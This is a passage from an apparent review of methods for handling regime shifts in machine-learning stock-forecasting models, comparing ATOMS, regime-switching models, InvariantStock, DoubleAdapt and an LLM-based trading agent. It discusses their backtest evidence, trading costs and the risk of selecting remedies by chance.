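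The ATOMS method chooses the type of model and its training window together each month. It sets aside a random fifth of the days in every past month and uses them to compare candidate models in pairs. For each comparison, it uses the longest stretch of recent history whose results differ from those of shorter stretches by no more than noise would explain. The simpler alternatives in the table use the same length of history for every comparison. The scores are out-of-sample R².

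| Method | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–2009 recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Last 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Last 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| All history | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Two-state regime model | −0.026 | −0.441 | 0.081 | −0.008 |

The best fixed length differed from one recession to the next, so a trader could not have chosen it from the previous recession's results. ATOMS beat every fixed length in every recession, though by only 0.002 in 2001 and 2007–2009.

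The trading results are less convincing because they depend on a very low assumed trading cost. Capponi and colleagues report a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.33 for ATOMS and 0.30 for the best fixed training window, with costs set at only 0.00016% of the amount traded. The ATOMS portfolio trades about 12 times its own value every month, so its costs come to about 0.02% a year. At 0.05% of the amount traded, they would be about 7% a year. The portfolio never fell more than 3% from its peak in 27 years, so it took little risk and probably earned less than 7% a year.

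The R² scores may also be too high. Some inputs are monthly figures that the researchers assign to every trading day of the month. If a figure covers that month, a forecast made on the 3rd uses returns up to the 30th. This would probably raise every method's score, so the ranking of the methods is better evidence than the scores.

For picking individual stocks, keeping old data seems to help. Quantpedia's *Design Choices in ML and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* summarises a study of US stocks by Minghui Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach, in which models trained on an expanding window earned 0.20% a month more than models trained on a rolling one, which drops old data. We would expect this if most signals weaken and few reverse.

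Regular retraining doesn't guarantee recovery. Sanderink's stock ranker, Chalvatzis's neural networks and Graziano's pair trade all did badly despite regular updates.

### A separate model for each regime

If the market alternates between familiar regimes, a developer can train one model on calm days and another on crisis days. The trader then has to identify the current regime, and any mistake means using the wrong model.

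Suppose a trader has one model for calm markets and another for crises, when the signal reverses. The right model earns 0.06% a day on average and the wrong one loses 0.06%. If a fifth of all days are crisis days, always using the calm model earns 0.036% a day. Switching models based on regime labels that are right on 75% of days earns only 0.030%, so the trader would do better to ignore the labels. If the labels are right on 90% of days, switching earns 0.048%, or about 3% a year more than always using the calm model.

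Trading costs can use up almost all of that 3%. If the wrong labels are scattered single days, each one makes the trader switch models and switch back. About 25 such days a year would mean 50 switches, which cost 2.5% at 0.05% each. With the switching chances used earlier, real regime changes would happen about eight times a year and cost another 0.4%. A label that is always two days late would be wrong on only about 6% of days and would cause no extra switches, so a slow label can be better than one that changes too often.

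In Capponi and colleagues' test, the two-state model, which has a separate linear formula for each state, did worst overall and traded the most. The states had some meaning, since they were correlated with the VIX, but the model had too little data. The data began in September 1987, so only about 700 trading days were available by the recession of 1990. If a fifth of them belonged to the volatile state, the model had about 140 days to estimate 130 coefficients. A regime model with five inputs would need far less data, so the result is stronger evidence against large regime models than against regime models in general.

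Days within one crisis resemble each other, so extra days of data help less than they would if the days were independent. The three recessions in this test involved an oil shock, the end of a technology boom and a banking crisis. A crisis model trained on the first two might have learned little about the third. But Capponi and colleagues suggest that a new crisis may resemble an earlier one more than it resembles the months just before it, which would fit the good result for "all history" in 2007–2009.

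A builder can also keep a single model and choose settings that work in several regimes. Le Grice did this with 2022, 2023 and 2024, but had no control to show that it helped.

### Signals that hold in every environment

*InvariantStock* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid having to identify regimes by finding inputs whose link to returns never changes. One neural network selects inputs and sets the rest to zero. Two other networks forecast each stock's return from the selected inputs, but only one of them also receives the month and year. If the date improves the forecast, the link between the inputs and returns must depend on the date. The first network therefore learns to select inputs for which the two forecasts agree. It must also select enough inputs to reconstruct the full set, which prevents it from keeping only a few. Only the forecaster without the date is needed for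 trading.

For China, the training data run from 1995 to 2016 and the test data from January 2020 to October 2022. For the US, the training data run from 1990 to 2018 and the test data from January 2021 to January 2024. FactorVAE is the closest control because *InvariantStock* uses it as the forecasting network and adds input selection. DoubleAdapt is a competing method that updates its model as new data arrive.

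| Method | RankIC, China | Annual return, China | RankIC, US | Annual return, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvariantStock | 0.101 | 83.2% | 0.002 | 58.1% |
| DoubleAdapt | 0.071 | 17.0% | −0.013 | 31.9% |
| FactorVAE | 0.045 | 0.6% | −0.003 | 9.5% |
| Holding all stocks equally | – | 12.6% | – | −5.5% |

The gain over FactorVAE in China is large. In the US, the model had almost no ranking skill but still returned 58% a year. It might have picked a few extreme stocks well while ranking the other 6,000 badly, but luck over three years could also explain the return. Cao and colleagues think the US data limited the method because the data contained only six price and volume inputs. The Chinese data had 26 inputs, from which the method mostly selected company fundamentals.

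The profits in China were also fragile. When Cao and colleagues let the network give inputs partial weights, RankIC stayed at about 0.10 but the portfolio's largest fall grew from 19% to 48%. The Chinese inputs also include the next day's opening price, which a trader would not know in time because the strategy buys at that price. The method gave that input little weight, which limits the problem.

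A signal can look invariant because the training data contain no period in which it failed. A method that selects invariant signals, trained on data from 2000–2019, would probably have kept a signal that relied on bonds rising when stocks fell. With data from the 1970s, it might have dropped the signal, but then it could not have used it in the years when it worked.

### Adapting every few weeks

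Rolling retraining normally fits a new model from scratch on all the data in the window. Fine-tuning keeps the existing model and adjusts it slightly using the newest data. Meta-learning replays many past updates and looks for a starting model that, after a small adjustment on one month's data, gives good forecasts for the next month.

*DoubleAdapt* (2023) updates its model every 20 trading days. Each update first rescales the inputs and labels so that the latest data and the coming data look more alike, then takes one training step from a learned starting point. The paper compares this method with DDG-DA (2022), which predicts what the next period's data will look like and gives more weight to past data that resemble the prediction.

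The tests covered the CSI 300 and CSI 500 indices of Chinese stocks from January 2017 to July 2020. The results are for one of four neural networks, averaged over ten runs. IC is the correlation between the values of forecasts and returns, not their ranks.

| Method | IC, CSI 300 | Excess return, CSI 300 | IC, CSI 500 | Excess return, CSI 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 0.063 | 9.3% | 0.067 | 12.0% |
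| DDG-DA | 0.062 | 9.7% | 0.067 | 12.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.063 | 11.7% | 0.064 | 16.3% |
| DoubleAdapt | 0.069 | 13.0% | 0.069 | 17.5% |

Compared with plain retraining across the four networks and two indices, DDG-DA had a lower IC in all eight cases but a higher return in six. DoubleAdapt had a higher IC in all eight, by 1% to 15%. Most of DoubleAdapt's extra return in the table came from simple fine-tuning rather than the more elaborate parts of the method.

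DoubleAdapt helped least when the market changed abruptly. The researchers sorted the 20-day periods by how much a simple update improved the forecasts. In the quarter of periods where it helped most, which they call gradual shifts, the IC rose from 0.064 with fine-tuning to 0.076 with DoubleAdapt. In the quarter where it helped least or did harm, which they call abrupt shifts, the IC rose only from 0.069 to 0.070. Each group contains only about 11 periods, but the result makes sense, because last month's data are little help in predicting a market that has just changed abruptly.

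Cao and colleagues' test of DoubleAdapt was external but not neutral, because they were promoting a competing method. In China, DoubleAdapt earned 4.4 percentage points a year more than holding all stocks equally. In the US, it made money even though its RankIC, the rank correlation between predicted and actual returns, was negative.

Work on other kinds of data suggests that updating a model helps only when the data have shifted. In *Black-Mamba* (2026), updating a forecasting model barely changed its errors on most real benchmark series, few of which had much concept shift, but improved it strongly on artificial series with built-in changes. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) found the clearest gains on seismic signals when the shift was strong or training data were scarce. In the seismic tests, however, the model could first train on labelled examples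 from the new conditions, and traders have few such examples just after a sudden shift.

Speed is a practical advantage of these methods. For one network on the CSI 300, DoubleAdapt took about a minute to make all its updates over the test, while retraining from scratch took 101 minutes. *HARd to Beat* (2024), a paper on forecasting volatility, estimates that refitting machine-learning models for each of 460 test observations would take about 460 times as long as fitting them once.

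Trading agents built on language models can adapt by rewriting their own instructions. *SHARP* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows only small edits to explicit rules, such as cutting optimistic forecasts by 30% when the VIX is above 25. A language model studies the 20 worst days in four months of trading and proposes edits, which the program rejects if they clearly worsen results on a separate month. The rules then stay fixed for a two-month test. When the researchers let the model rewrite its instructions freely, the return on a group of AI stocks fell from about +33% to −12%. They think the free version was reacting to noise, which is plausible, but the comparison covers only 16 stocks over a few months.

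In *Portfolio Optimization Proxies under Label Scarcity and Regime Shifts*, Chattopadhyay (2026) limits adaptation differently. The model is fine-tuned on recent data, then reset to its original state before the next update so that errors can't build up. The evidence is thin, with only 104 real labelled examples, and the test on new assets covered the same years as the training data.

### Choosing a remedy is also a search

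A researcher who tries several remedies on past shifts and keeps the best one is searching over backtests, so the winner's results need the same correction for luck as any other strategy's. The tests so far cover very few shifts:

| Remedy | Test period | Trading costs charged | Shifts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS and the two-state regime model | 1990–2016 | Almost none | Three recessions |
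| InvariantStock | 2020–2022 in China, 2021–2024 in the US | 0.15% per trade | One or two in each market |
| DDG-DA and DoubleAdapt | 2017 to July 2020 | Default settings of Qlib, an open-source trading platform | One large one, the COVID crash |
| SHARP | Three two-month windows in 2025–2026 | 0.05% per trade | Three at most |

With so few shifts, a remedy can easily come first by chance. If five remedies were equally good, there would be a 52% chance that some remedy came first in at least two of three shifts.

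Results also depend on many smaller choices within each remedy. Robeco's *Better by design* (2024) reports that Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach built 1,056 models by varying seven such choices, including the type of window. The models' Sharpe ratios ranged from 0.08 to 1.82 before trading costs. Quantpedia's *The Impact of Methodological Choices on Machine Learning Portfolios* describes a similar study of 1,152 strategies, in which the variation caused by such choices was often larger than the ordinary standard error. A researcher could therefore probably make a particular remedy look good by choosing favorable settings.

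A remedy can still be tested fairly if it is fixed in advance. ATOMS chooses a new window every month, but the rule for choosing it never changes and uses only past data, so its 323 monthly choices count as one trial. Capponi and colleagues designed the rule knowing how all three recessions had turned out, so the rule itself was not fixed in advance. But they have published their code, and their data end in 2016, so anyone who extends the inputs could run the same rule on later years, including the crash of 2020, the interest rate rises of 2022 and the tariff sell-off of April 2025.

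A trader can run a similar test by writing down the window, the retraining schedule and the costs, then running the old model on paper alongside the retrained one, but the test is slow. If the two models' returns have a correlation of 0.9 and retraining adds 0.3 to the annual Sharpe ratio, the difference would take about nine years to reach two standard errors.
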